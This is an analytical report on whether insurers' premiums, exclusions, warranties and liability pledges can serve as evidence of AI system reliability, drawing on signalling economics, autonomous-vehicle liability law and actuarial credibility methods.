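# Insurance, warranties and liability pledges as evidence of AI reliability

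## What insurers and sellers could reveal about AI reliability

Insurers, carmakers and AI companies regularly decide whether to pay when an AI system fails, up to what amount and at what price. An insurance signal is any such decision that outsiders can observe and treat as evidence of the system's reliability, such as a premium, a cap on payouts, an exclusion for AI losses, a warranty or a public promise to cover damage. A firm that loses money when it misjudges a system's failures has a reason to estimate them well, and it may hold test results, usage logs or claims records that nobody else has. Outsiders may therefore be able to infer some of what the firm knows from its decisions. The forecasting question is whether they can, and whether they can do so before the same information appears in benchmarks (fixed sets of scored test tasks) and published safety data.

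Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that insurers bear the cost of their own coverage decisions, while auditors and consultants who vouch for AI systems have little money at stake if they are wrong. Several of them work for firms that sell AI cover, and some of their own evidence weakens the argument. In a survey of the Lloyd's of London market, nearly half the respondents, almost all of them underwriters, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. In a separate survey of businesses, only one in five reported a mature model for governing autonomous agents. Trout and colleagues also estimate that, as of March 2026, over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in older policies that neither name nor exclude AI. Insurers made no pricing decision about AI in those policies, so forecasters can't use them to judge AI reliability. Many insurers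 have evidently not yet investigated AI risk, despite having a financial motive to do so.

### Reliability and capability

Most benchmarks measure capability, which is what a system can do at its best or on a typical attempt. Reliability covers how often the system does its task correctly in real use, how consistent it is, and how bad its failures are. A system that does well on single steps can still be unreliable on tasks with many steps. Suppose an AI agent, a system that plans and acts with little human oversight, gets each step right 95% of the time, errors at different steps are independent, and no later step repairs an earlier mistake. It would finish a 20-step task without error about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). At 99% per step it would do so about 82% of the time, and to finish nine tasks in ten it would need about 99.5% per step. An improvement from 95% to 99% would look modest on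 a benchmark of single steps, but it would cut the share of failed tasks a customer sees from 64% to 18%.

Agents with the same average success rate can differ in other ways too. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) split reliability into consistency, robustness to changed conditions, predictability (whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results) and safety. To measure consistency of outcome, they run each task several times, calculate its success rate *p*, and average (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks. If two agents each succeed half the time overall, one that always succeeds on half the tasks and always fails on the rest scores 1, while one with an even chance on every task scores 0. Only the first agent's owner can learn which tasks to keep away from it.

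Rabanser and colleagues measure an agent's safety by multiplying the probability that it breaks a rule by the severity of the harm when it does. An insurer calculates expected loss in the same way, multiplying claim frequency by average claim size. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall score because an average would hide the danger of an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the other 1%. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) says that agents commonly follow this pattern, with mostly benign failures and a few catastrophic ones. Rabanser and colleagues also found that large gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability across 15 models released over 24 months, all from early 2026 or before.

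Insurance should provide more direct evidence of reliability than of capability. Trout and colleagues point out that companies do not deploy agents that cannot do the job, so claims come from systems that somebody trusted enough to use. There is little public data that directly measures failures in these systems. Trout and colleagues tried to build an AI equivalent of road deaths per mile. They found that from 2023 to 2025 an index of incidents grew by roughly 100% a year while an index of usage grew by roughly 350% a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% over the period. They consider the data too noisy and the period too short for strong conclusions. They also see the worst incidents becoming more expensive, so losses may not fall even if the incident rate does.

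### Who decides and who pays

A primary insurer sells the policy and pays the claims. It often passes part of the risk to a reinsurer, which insures insurers, either for a whole class of policies or for one large risk. A managing general agent (MGA) is a specialist firm that an insurer authorises to choose customers and set terms. MGAs are common in new lines of business where established insurers lack technical staff. A broker finds cover for the buyer and carries none of the risk. The buyers include the AI developer, which builds the system, and the deployer, which uses it in its own organisation. Often one company, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, provides the underlying model and another, such as Cursor, builds a product on top of it.

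When an MGA launches an AI policy, the capital at risk usually belongs to the insurer or reinsurer behind it, so a forecaster should give more weight to who that backer is and how much it has committed than to the launch itself. A reinsurer might refuse to cover AI agents even if each one rarely fails, because a defect in one model could produce claims from thousands of customers at once. Three model providers account for over 80% of deployments, according to a figure that Trout and colleagues cite. The deployer may also know far more than the insurer about how its own agent behaves, which invites adverse selection, where the deployers with the riskiest agents are the most eager to buy cover.

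### What an outsider can observe

The signals fall into three groups. Underwriting decisions are an insurer's choices about whom to cover, at what price and on what terms. Warranties and performance guarantees oblige a seller or its insurer to pay if a system performs below a stated level. Liability pledges are sellers' voluntary promises to pay more for harm than the law requires. Guarantees and pledges can signal quality because they cost the seller of a bad product more than the seller of a good one.

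| Signal | Who decides | Where an outsider may find it | What usually stays private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premium | Insurer or MGA | Rate filings, where a state requires them | The price a particular business pays |
| Limit (the most a policy will pay) | Insurer, MGA and reinsurer | Press releases, product pages | The limit each customer buys |
| Exclusion or refusal | Insurer | Policy forms on file with regulators, trade press | How many policies carry the exclusion |
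| Warranty or performance guarantee | Seller or insurer | Product pages, standard contract terms | Negotiated thresholds and payouts |
| Liability pledge | Carmaker or AI developer | Press releases, terms of service | Claims received and paid |

In the United States, insurers file many of their prices and policy forms with state regulators. The regulators' national association, the NAIC, gives the public online access to filings from participating states through its *System for Electronic Rates and Forms Filing*. Less information is public about business insurance. The NAIC's *Surplus Lines Producer Licenses* explains that surplus lines insurers, which take risks that ordinary licensed insurers do not want, are generally exempt from rate and form regulation. Most states require a broker to search the licensed market before going to these insurers, commonly by collecting three refusals. A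 refusal can therefore leave a written record, though often only in the broker's files. A large company can waive the search if it employs or retains a qualified risk manager, pays more than $100,000 a year in commercial premiums and passes one test of size, such as annual revenue above $50 million.

Insurers could end up disclosing even less about their rates. In July, NCOIL (2026), an association of state legislators, re-adopted a model bill under which insurers would not file commercial rates at all. The bill has no legal force unless a state enacts it.

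Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products, endorsements and exclusions. Signed contracts are generally not public, so they counted a threat as covered when the insurer's product page named it, and they treat the total as an upper bound. They recorded cover as unclear when the only evidence was a single trade-press article. Their map is a good guide to what insurers advertise, but it cannot show whether an insurer would pay a given claim. Public incident databases seldom help with this, since they rarely record what an incident cost.

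### What a premium contains

An insurer bases a premium on the loss it expects over the policy period. That loss depends partly on exposure, the amount of activity the policy covers, so a firm that runs many AI customer-service agents should pay more than one that occasionally uses the same model to summarise a document. The insurer then adds a loading for expenses, profit and uncertainty, including the possibility that one fault causes losses for many customers at once.

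Only part of a policy's price reflects how often a system fails. When losses are more variable, an insurer must hold more capital even if the expected loss is the same, and customers pay for that capital. Prices also rise when insurers are short of capital and fall when they compete hard for business. An expensive policy may therefore reflect frequent failures, the insurer's uncertainty about how often the system fails, or a bad year in an unrelated line of insurance.

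### Levels of driving automation and who is liable

Who pays for a car crash depends heavily on how much of the driving the car does. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sets out the standard scale, from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (full automation everywhere). Levels 2, 3 and 4 matter most for liability.

- **Level 2, partial automation.** The car steers and controls its speed. The driver watches the road, responds to hazards and supervises the system the whole time.
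- **Level 3, conditional automation.** The car does all the driving under set conditions, such as slow motorway traffic. The person behind the wheel need not watch the road but must take over when the car issues a request or something on it plainly breaks.
- **Level 4, high automation.** The car does all the driving under set conditions and also brings itself to a safe stop if it fails or reaches the edge of those conditions. Anyone inside is a passenger.

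The manufacturer determines a vehicle's level of driving automation, which describes how the human and the system divide the driving, not how reliable the system is. Someone who ignores the road at Level 2 still counts as the driver. An airport shuttle on an enclosed course can be Level 4 with far simpler technology than a Level 3 car needs on open roads in bad weather.

According to Nolo's consumer legal guide *Who Is Liable in a Self-Driving Car Crash?*, the ordinary rules for car accidents typically apply at Level 2, so an at-fault driver or the driver's insurer normally pays. The manufacturer can also be held liable. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned Tesla 33% of the responsibility for a fatal 2019 crash in which the driver reached for a phone while the car's Autopilot driver-assistance system was on. The award came to about $243 million. Three state attorneys general were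 asking an appeals court to overturn or reduce it, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) reported in July in *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡*.

Liability is least clear at Level 3. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Self-Driving Vehicles* explains that both the manufacturer and the person may face claims if the car asks for help too late or the person fails to respond. Some carmakers have retreated from Level 3 for this reason, but such decisions are hard to interpret because a company may fear its own software or only the courts. At Level 4, the likely defendants are the vehicle's manufacturer, the developer of the driving system and any remote operator. The United States has no federal statute that settles who is liable, so state law and ordinary product-liability claims decide it. Britain has a more definite scheme under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, in which licensed companies answer for how an automated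 vehicle drives, the driver is immune from criminal liability for its driving while the system is engaged, and insurers meet civil claims from other road users.

A pledge's value as evidence depends on who would be liable without it. A carmaker that promises to pay for crashes at Level 2 takes on losses that would normally fall on drivers, but a robotaxi operator that makes the same promise may owe most of the money anyway.

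### Three tests for a signal

A forecaster can ask whether a signal is informative, whether it is independent of public data, and whether it comes earlier than that data.

An insurer's or seller's action is evidence of reliability if they would probably have acted differently had the system been less reliable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that insurers offer cover to 80% of reliable systems and 40% of unreliable ones. An offer then doubles the odds that a system is reliable, so a forecaster who began at even odds moves to two to one. If insurers would cover both kinds equally, perhaps because the limit is too small to worry them, an offer doesn't change the odds. It also matters how closely premiums reflect each company's risk. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) discusses a warning by the scholars Schwarcz and Wolff, who expect insurers to find it very hard to price the risk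 of a particular frontier AI company, as cyber insurers have with their own customers. Premiums might still be roughly right, in which case a forecaster could learn something from them about the industry but very little about one developer.

A signal is independent to the extent that it adds to the evidence a forecaster already has. Trout and colleagues want insurers to make up for missing claims records with usage data from model providers and tests of each customer's system, including deliberate attempts to break it. A premium based on such private results carries new information. If an underwriter instead bases the premium on a published benchmark score, a forecaster who has already seen the score would count the same evidence twice by treating the premium as further support.

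Lead time is how long a signal appears before other public evidence shows the same level of reliability, or the same change in it. Annual renewal limits the lead time insurance can offer. Trout and colleagues report that the length of tasks agents can complete alone doubles roughly every four months, so it would double about three times during a one-year policy, and past claims may describe systems that customers have since replaced. Tests of the current version could provide evidence earlier than public data does, provided the insurer repeats them and the resulting price or refusal becomes visible in time.

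## Theory of when a guarantee separates good products from bad

Since the 1970s, economists have studied how sellers who know more than their customers can prove the quality of what they sell. George Akerlof, Michael Spence and Joseph Stiglitz shared the 2001 Nobel prize in economics, and researchers have used their models to explain many kinds of contract (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2001), including warranties. Under some conditions, a seller's promise to pay for failures shows that a product is reliable. In rival theories, the promise depends on who can best prevent failures, which may have little to do with quality.

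### Two sellers and one guarantee

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) uses second-hand cars as its main example. Owners know whether their car is sound but buyers do not, so buyers offer one price based on average quality. Owners of good cars find that price too low and don't sell. The average quality of the cars on sale then falls, buyers offer less, and more owners of good cars decide not to sell.

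A company with a good AI system can be forced out of the market if customers can't tell its system from a bad one. Suppose one company sells a system that fails on 1% of tasks and another sells one that fails on 5%. Each company knows its own failure rate, but customers don't. A customer would pay $100 a task for a system that never failed, and each failure costs the customer $1,000. The good system is then worth $90 a task and the bad one $50, so a customer who thinks a system is equally likely to be good or bad will pay at most $70. If the good system costs $75 a task to supply, its maker leaves the market.

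If either company can promise to pay customers $1,000 for every failure, the promise costs the good seller an average of $10 a task and the bad seller $50. Without a guarantee, customers expect to lose an average of $30 a task, so they will pay $30 more for a guaranteed system. The good seller gains $20 a task by offering the guarantee and the bad seller would lose $20, so only the good seller offers it. Economists call this a separating equilibrium because sellers of different quality behave differently, which lets customers tell them apart. In a pooling equilibrium, all sellers behave alike, so customers learn nothing about quality from what they do.

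Fine print can turn separation into pooling. If the terms exclude 80% of failures, the guarantee costs the good seller $2 a task and the bad seller $10. Customers who overlook the terms still pay $30 more, so both companies offer the guarantee and it no longer distinguishes them. A larger reward has the same effect. If a guarantee without fine print also attracts publicity and new customers, bringing the total gain to $60 a task, the bad seller pays out $50 and keeps $10, so it offers the guarantee too.

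A forecaster can calculate the failure rate below which a seller profits from offering a guarantee. It is *G*/(*sD*), where *G* is the seller's gain per task from offering the guarantee, *D* is the payment per failure and *s* is the share of failures that lead to payment.

| Gain per task | Failures that qualify | Cost to good seller | Cost to bad seller | Break-even failure rate | Who offers it |
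|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $30 | 100% | $10 | $50 | 3% | Good seller only |
| $30 | 20% | $2 | $10 | 15% | Both |
| $60 | 100% | $10 | $50 | 6% | Both |
| $60 | 20% | $2 | $10 | 30% | Both |

In the first case, the guarantee implies that the seller expects to fail on fewer than 3% of tasks. In the last, it implies only that the seller expects to fail on fewer than 30%, which could be true of either company. A bigger payment could make the guarantee informative again. With a gain of $60 and no fine print, only the good seller would profit from promising between $1,200 and $6,000 per failure.

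Customers who never claim weaken a guarantee as much as exclusions do. In *Warranties as Signals of Product Quality*, a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, Golding (1982) assumed that half of all customers never claim. In the two-seller example, that would cut the guarantee's cost to $5 a task for one company and $25 for the other, and both would offer it for a gain of $30. Golding also let firms choose how much delay and trouble a claim involves, and found that they have no incentive to minimise either. Customers who never claim cannot just buy from firms that serve only them, because a firm that never pays has no reason to maintain quality.

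### Warranties as disclosure

Spence's 1977 paper *Consumer Misperceptions, Product Failure, and Producer Liability* gave the signalling theory its standard form. In its model, many sellers compete, and a seller's costs depend on the quality of its product. High-quality firms offer larger warranties because they expect to pay out less often. Wehrt (1998) explains in the literature survey *Warranties* that the customers who would lose most from a failure buy the better-covered product from the better firm in this model.

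Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, reached a different result for a single seller whom customers have never dealt with. Grossman began with disclosures that anyone can check. A seller of boxed apples may stay silent about the number in a box but may not lie. If the seller labels a box as holding at least six apples, a sensible buyer concludes that it holds exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said seven. A buyer who sees no label assumes the box is empty. Every seller therefore does best by disclosing the true number.

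Quality is often too complicated to state or check in this way, but a breakdown is easy to observe. Grossman showed that a warranty against breakdown can then replace disclosure. If the product works with probability *π*, sells for *p* and pays *w* when it fails, the seller's average revenue is *p* − (1 − *π*)*w*. A full warranty sets *w* equal to the customer's whole loss, so the customer doesn't care how often the product fails and will pay any seller the same price.

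In the two-seller example, a system with a full $1,000 guarantee is worth $100 a task to the customer, whoever makes it. After payouts, the good seller keeps $90 and the bad seller keeps $50. Suppose a seller instead offers only $400 per failure and charges $93 a task. A customer who believed the system was good would value the offer at $94, less a little for the remaining risk, and might accept. But the good seller would keep only $89, so it would rather offer the full guarantee, while the bad seller would keep $73 instead of $50. The customer should therefore conclude that the offer comes from the bad seller and refuse it.

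In Grossman's result, sellers of every quality offer full cover at the same price, and Grossman notes that customers therefore cannot work out a seller's quality from that contract. Only a refusal to give full cover reveals anything about quality. The two-seller example moves towards the same outcome. Once only the good seller offers a guarantee, customers recognise systems without one as bad and pay $50 for them. A guaranteed system is still worth $100, so the gain from offering a guarantee rises from $30 to $50. The guarantee costs the bad seller exactly $50, so that seller no longer loses by offering it.

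Competition can still drive the bad seller out. Wehrt compares each firm's combined spending on production and warranty payments. If the good system costs $75 a task to supply and the bad one $45, full cover raises their costs to $85 and $95, and the good seller can undercut its rival. If the good system costs $88 to supply, the totals are $98 and $95. The bad seller then wins the market with a full guarantee on a system that fails five times as often. A guarantee is therefore the strongest evidence of reliability when the reliable system is not much more expensive to build.

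These results assume that customers have a realistic idea of how often products fail. Spence found that competing firms offer no warranties if customers are indifferent to risk and systematically underestimate failure rates. If customers thought each AI system failed a third as often as it does, they would value the bad seller's guarantee at about $17 a task, though it costs $50 to provide, and the good seller's at about $3, though it costs $10. Neither company could sell a guarantee at cost, so the absence of guarantees would reflect customers' optimism about failure rates.

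Grossman was surprised that sellers did not use warranties more. People can buy theft insurance, for instance, but not from the company that sells them a burglar alarm. Grossman had assumed that customers cannot affect the chance that a product fails. Most later explanations of why sellers don't use warranties more start by dropping that assumption.

### When customers can prevent failures

In 1981 the legal scholar George Priest offered a different account, the investment theory. Tan (1988), in *Monopoly Provision of Product Warranties*, summarises it as dividing responsibility between manufacturer and customer so that a product lasts longer. The manufacturer covers the failures it can prevent more cheaply than the customer can, and exclusions leave the rest to the customer. Wehrt describes terms that fit this account. Warranties commonly exclude commercial use and poor maintenance, and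 they lapse if the owner tries to open the product. Parts the owner cannot reach often have longer cover.

On this view, the fine print that excluded 80% of failures could be sensible. Customers choose what data and permissions to give an AI system, and they may be able to prevent most failures cheaply. The narrower guarantee can still separate the two sellers if customers understand it and pay accordingly, because any gain between $2 and $10 a task would lead only the good seller to offer it. A forecaster needs to know whether customers control the excluded failures. An exclusion for tasks run on out-of-date customer records fits Priest's account much better than an exclusion for factual errors by the system.

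Some failures depend on both how well a product is made and how carefully it is used. Wehrt gives the example of a car engine. Cooper and Ross (1985), in *Product Warranties and Double Moral Hazard*, analysed products of this kind. Moral hazard means taking less care because someone else will pay, and here it affects both sides. Coricelli and Luini, in *Double Moral Hazard*, explain the model in two stages. The seller and customer first agree on a price and a warranty. The seller then chooses the product's quality and the customer chooses how much care to take, and neither can observe the other's choice. The seller has little reason to build well without a warranty, and the customer has little reason to be careful with a full one, so they agree on partial cover.

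Suppose a customer of the good AI system can check the inputs to each task for $15, which reduces the failure rate from 4% to 1%. Without a guarantee, checking is worthwhile because it reduces the customer's expected losses by $30 a task. With a full guarantee, the customer stops checking, failures quadruple and the seller's expected payout rises from $10 to $40 a task. With checking, the total cost to both sides would have been $25, made up of $15 for the check and $10 for the remaining failures. To keep customers checking, the guarantee must leave them with at least $500 of each $1,000 loss. A $500 limit would therefore not show that the seller lacks confidence in the system.

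Tan shows that products with more generous warranties can have lower observed reliability, because generous cover gives the customer less incentive to look after the product, even though it gives the seller more incentive to improve it. These products fail less often if the seller's quality matters more than the customer's care, and more often if the customer's care matters more. Several field studies had already found only weak links between warranties and quality.

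The better product may even carry the weaker warranty. Lutz's 1988 working paper, *Warranties as Signals Under Consumer Moral Hazard*, added customer care that the seller cannot observe to a model close to Grossman's. The published version, Lutz (1989), proved that a seller can signal high quality with a low warranty and a low price. The two AI systems show how this could happen. Suppose the bad system fails on 5% of tasks whether or not customers check their inputs. Cutting the guarantee from $1,000 to $400 makes customers check, which reduces the good seller's payouts from $40 to $4 a task and the bad seller's from $50 to $20. If customers pay $33 less per task with the weaker guarantee, the good seller gains $3 by choosing it and the bad seller would lose $3, so customers can infer that a system with the weaker guarantee is the good one.

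A weak warranty can also have causes other than poor quality. *Why Do We Observe Minimal Warranties?* attributes minimal warranties to customers who buy extra cover from an independent insurer. Those customers take less care, which raises the manufacturer's own warranty costs and leads it to offer less. *Warranty Signalling and Reputation* explains that when customers know an established product well but know little about a new entrant's, the entrant may offer the longer warranty even though its product is less reliable. A start-up's guarantee may therefore be larger than an established AI developer's simply because customers know less about the start-up's product.

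The length of a guarantee is also hard to interpret. Lutz and Dybvig found that the best warranty is generous for an initial period and then stops. Coricelli and Luini explain that the manufacturer sets quality once, before the sale, while the customer has to take care of the product throughout its life. A short, generous warranty makes the manufacturer pay for poor quality without discouraging the customer from maintaining the product later. This reasoning applies poorly to AI systems that the provider keeps updating, since their quality can change during a contract. A guarantee that expires after a few months gives the provider no incentive to keep later versions reliable.

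### What a customer's choice of cover reveals

Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz's 1976 paper *Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets* considers the reverse case, in which the customer knows the risk and the insurer does not. The insurer can offer a set of policies designed so that customers reveal their risk by which one they choose.

Suppose an insurer covers companies that use the two AI systems but cannot tell which company uses which. It offers to pay the full $1,000 per failure for a premium of $50 a task, or $100 per failure for a premium of $1 a task. A company with the good system chooses the small policy, since its premium and uninsured losses average $10 a task. A company with the bad system would average $46 a task with the small policy, $4 less than with full cover, but it would bear 90% of every loss. A company that dislikes risk will pay the extra $4 to avoid those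 losses.

For this to work, the cheap policy must offer limited cover. If it paid $500 per failure for $5, the costs of the company with the bad system would average $30 a task, and it would probably buy the policy too. Safe customers therefore get less cover than they want. Rothschild and Stiglitz found that no single policy for everyone can last in a competitive market, because a rival insurer can always lure away the safest customers by offering slightly less cover at a lower price. When risky customers are few, the market may have no stable outcome.

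A large guarantee from a seller can be a sign that its AI system is reliable, but a customer's purchase of a large insurance policy can suggest that the customer expects losses. A company that accepts a high deductible, the part of each loss it pays itself, may be confident in its AI system. It may also just be rich enough to absorb the losses, so the choice is more informative among companies of similar size.

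### Pledges with an insurer behind them

A seller that promises more than it could pay may need an insurer to back the promise. In *Insuring the Fallback*, Bauer (2026) models how this insurance affects what clients can infer from the promise. The model covers professional work that AI now does well, such as radiology reports, audits and translations. Clients want to know whether a firm's staff still have enough practice to catch the machine's errors, but they can't judge this from a fluent report that a machine could have written. A firm can show it with a liability pledge, because a firm with skilled staff lets fewer errors through and expects to pay less often.

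Bauer illustrates the model with invented values. The AI fails on 25% of jobs. A competent firm catches 84% of those failures, and a firm that has let its skills decay catches 17%. A client can prove 60% of the failures that get through. If the firms carried the whole risk themselves, each $1,000 of pledge would cost the competent firm about $24 a job and the other about $124. As with the two AI sellers, the pledge separates the firms if the gain from offering it falls between those two figures.

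Insurance can remove the difference in what the pledge costs good and bad sellers. Suppose both AI sellers fully insure their $1,000 pledges with an insurer that can't distinguish them and charges each the average expected loss of $30 a task. The pledge then costs both the same, so buyers can't use it to tell them apart. If each seller keeps 40% of the risk, the good seller pays an average of $22 a task in premium and payouts, and the bad seller $38. The pledge would then separate them only if the gain from offering it were between $22 and $38 a task, compared with between $10 and $50 without insurance.

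Bauer uses the expression *r* + (1 + *λ*)(1 − *r*)*q* to measure how much of the difference in expected cost between good and bad sellers remains when the pledge is insured. Here *r* is the share of the pledge the seller leaves uninsured, *λ* is the insurer's percentage mark-up on expected losses, and *q* is the probability that an audit reveals the seller's true quality. A value of 1 means the insured pledge separates sellers as well as an uninsured one. With *r* at 40% and *λ* at 25%, the value is 0.40 without an audit and 1.15 with one that always reveals quality. It can exceed 1 because an audited bad seller pays the mark-up on a larger expected loss than a good seller does.

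An insurer that does not audit can make a pledge larger without making it more informative. Suppose a seller insures 90% of the risk and raises its pledge to $10,000 per failure. At the average premium, the pledge costs the good seller $280 a task and the bad seller $320. The $40 difference is the same as for an uninsured pledge of $1,000. The larger pledge separates the sellers only if the gain is between $280 and $320, so it works for bigger jobs but over a range that is no wider. Bauer proves that, in general, only the seller's own capital determines the width of that range when there is no audit. In Bauer's illustration, the range shifts upward mostly because insurers charge competent firms the average for their whole profession. A $10 million policy limit may therefore be weaker evidence of a seller's reliability than a much smaller limit from an insurer that has tested the seller's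 work.

Bauer also finds that an insurer acting alone would choose not to audit, because audits cost money and would end the overcharging of competent firms. In the illustration, an insurer that charges the professional average and never audits pays those firms back only 26% of their premiums. An outsider could take such low payouts for evidence of unexpectedly good performance. Sellers and clients would gain from an audit, and Bauer suggests they could pay for one if there were a disclosure standard for insurers' checks.

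Clients need the pledge less when they learn what the audit found. In the illustration, if 35% of an insurer's findings reach clients, pledges work for the widest range of jobs when the audit is 82% precise. If 95% reach them, the best precision falls to about 16%, because a more precise audit would make most pledges redundant. A forecaster who has read a published audit should give little extra weight to a pledge backed by it.

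In the model, a pledge is weaker evidence about the AI than about the firm offering it. The AI's failure rate raises the cost of a pledge by the same proportion for skilled and less skilled firms, which differ only in their ability to catch errors. A law firm's guarantee on AI-drafted contracts may therefore reflect its lawyers' skill more than the software's reliability. Bauer expects such pledges to become harder to use as AI improves, because less skilled firms will catch more errors and the difference between firms will shrink.

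Bauer's numbers are not estimates, and the model lets each firm offer either one standard pledge or none. Under the same conditions, a second equilibrium can exist in which no firm offers a pledge, so the absence of pledges is weak evidence of poor quality. Bauer proposes testing the theory on firms affected by the generative-AI exclusions that insurers introduced in January 2026, but has not yet done so.

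### Conditions for an informative pledge

A pledge is good evidence of reliability only to the extent that it meets the following conditions.

- The seller knows how often its system fails. Wehrt distinguishes manufacturing flaws, which affect some units, from design flaws, which affect all of them, and notes that a seller unaware of a design flaw will offer a warranty by mistake. An AI model's flaws are design flaws, since every copy shares them.
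- The gain from the pledge is more than it would cost a reliable seller and less than it would cost an unreliable one. The gain includes publicity, which outsiders can rarely measure, so a forecaster should calculate the break-even failure rate for several plausible values.
- Most failures that the seller could have prevented lead to payment. Customers must be able to notice and prove them, and claiming must be worth the trouble.
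- The seller can pay. A company that might close before the claims arrive risks little by promising a large sum, unless it has set money aside or an insurer is bound to pay.
- The seller bears much of the cost itself, or pays a premium based on an examination of its own system.
- The terms leave customers with a reason to take care. Otherwise the pledge may itself raise the failure rate, and later claims will partly measure the customers' carelessness.
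- Some comparable sellers have declined to make the same pledge. If every seller offers it, the pledge cannot rank them, though its terms may still put an upper limit on the failure rate that any of them expects.

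## Actuarial arithmetic and what a premium says about failure rates

An insurer that covers an AI system has to turn its estimate of how often the system fails into a price. An outsider who sees the price can try to recover the estimate by working backwards. Actuaries, the specialists who calculate premiums, use a formula of this kind:

premium = (frequency × severity + risk loading) / (1 − expense and profit share)

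Frequency is the number of claims the insurer expects during the policy, severity is their average cost, and the product of the two is the expected loss. The risk loading is the part of the loading that covers uncertainty. Dividing by the last term adds enough to cover the expenses and profit that the insurer takes as a share of the premium. OpenActTexts' *Premium Foundations*, a chapter of a free actuarial textbook, has nearly the same formula, with fixed expenses in place of the risk loading.

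### Working back from a premium

Suppose a company pays $100,000 a year to insure an AI customer-service agent. If expenses and profit take 35%, $65,000 remains. If $25,000 of that is risk loading, the insurer expects to pay $40,000 in claims. At $20,000 per claim, that is 2 claims a year.

Outsiders rarely know the loading or the average claim, and the answer is sensitive to both.

| Risk loading | Average claim | Claims a year |
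|---|---|---|
| $25,000 | $20,000 | 2 |
| $0 to $50,000 | $20,000 | 3.25 to 0.75 |
| $25,000 | $10,000 to $40,000 | 4 to 1 |
| $0 to $50,000 | $10,000 to $40,000 | 6.5 to 0.4 |

The upper figures are more useful than the lower ones. An insurer that wants to cover its costs from a $100,000 premium cannot expect more than 3.25 claims of $20,000 each, however small its loading. Expected claims could slightly exceed this limit, because insurers also earn investment income and may accept a small loss on the policy itself.

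Most failures never lead to a claim, so the claim rate understates the failure rate. If the agent handles 100,000 conversations a year, 2 claims amount to one per 50,000 conversations. If one failure in 100 leads to a claim, the agent fails in one conversation in 500. If only one in 1,000 does, it fails in one conversation in 50. The premium is the same in both cases, so the outsider also needs evidence of how often customers complain and sue.

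An exact premium can make the insurer's estimate look more accurate than it is. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *Ratemaking* (2001) warns against confusing the precision of a rate manual with its accuracy, because the manual's rates combine statistics with professional judgement.

### Shared faults and the risk loading

The loading can be much larger than the expected loss when one fault affects many customers. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance of losing $100,000 in a given year. The expected loss is $1,000 per company per year. The insurer wants enough money to pay all claims in at least 199 years out of 200, and its investors want an extra 5% a year on the capital they put at risk.

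Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance per year of a $100,000 loss, and wants enough money to pay every claim in at least 199 years out of 200. If the losses are independent, it needs $1.9 million, enough for 19 claims. The expected-loss part of the premiums supplies $1 million, and a 5% return on the other $900,000 adds $45 per company. If all the companies use the same AI model and one defect would cause all 1,000 losses together, the insurer needs $100 million, and the return on the missing $99 million adds $4,950 per company. Before expenses, the premium is $1,045 if the losses are independent and $5,950 if they occur together, although each company's chance of a loss is 1% in both cases.

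Insurers with little capital have a further reason to charge more. IRMI's *Fair Premiums, Risk Margins, and Solvency Considerations in Commercial Insurance Pricing* explains that a small insurance programme with volatile losses has to set premiums at a higher level of confidence because regulators worry it could run out of money. Two insurers with the same opinion of an AI system could therefore quote very different prices to insure it.

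### How much a claims record reveals

A company with no claims last year may have a reliable AI system or may have been lucky. Actuaries deal with this by blending the customer's own record with the average for similar customers:

estimate = *Z* × customer's own claim rate + (1 − *Z*) × average claim rate

*Z* is the credibility of the customer's record and lies between 0 and 1. O'Reilly's *Limited fluctuation credibility theory* traces the oldest way of choosing *Z*, limited-fluctuation credibility, to a 1914 paper by Mowbray. The method grew out of workers' compensation insurance.

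The method starts from the number of claims needed to justify using a record on its own. A common standard requires a 90% probability that the number of claims falls within 5% of its true average. If claims occur independently and at a steady rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its mean. For large numbers of claims, this is close to a normal distribution, which has 90% of its values within 1.645 standard deviations of the mean. With *n* expected claims, 1.645 × √*n* must be no more than 0.05 × *n*, so *n* must be at least (1.645/0.05)², or about 1,082.

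An insurer needs more than 1,082 claims when claims vary in size or arrive in clusters, as OpenActTexts' *Experience Rating Using Credibility Theory* shows. To estimate total losses and not just the number of claims, the insurer multiplies 1,082 by 1 + *c*², where *c* is the standard deviation of claim size divided by its mean. If *c* is 3, because a few claims are very large, it needs about 10,800 claims. For clustered claims, the multiplier is the variance of the number of claims divided by its mean. If every fault in an AI model produced ten claims at once, the multiplier would be 10, and the insurer would need about 10,800 claims just to estimate their frequency.

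A record of *n* claims has a credibility *Z* of √(*n*/1,082) when *n* is below 1,082. Suppose similar companies average 2 claims a year and one customer has 4 in a year. Its record has a credibility of about 0.06, so the insurer estimates its claim rate at 2.12 a year. A customer with 2 claims a year would need 541 years to reach full credibility.

Hans Bühlmann's method also accounts for how much customers differ. Its formula is *Z* = *n*/(*n* + *k*), where *n* is now the number of years of data and *k* is the average random variance in one customer's yearly claims divided by the variance of the true claim rates across customers. In the example, the random variance is 2, because the variance of a Poisson distribution equals its mean. If customers' true rates have a standard deviation of 1 claim a year, *k* is 2 and one year of data has a credibility of one third. The estimate for the customer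 with 4 claims is then 2.67. If the standard deviation is only 0.2, *k* is 50 and the estimate is 2.04.

Mahler (1986), in *An Actuarial Note on Credibility Parameters*, found that the two methods roughly agree when the full-credibility standard is eight times *k*, with *k* expressed in claims. In the example, a *k* of 2 years equals 4 claims, so the standard would be about 32 claims. An insurer that used 1,082 claims would respond far too slowly to real differences between these customers.

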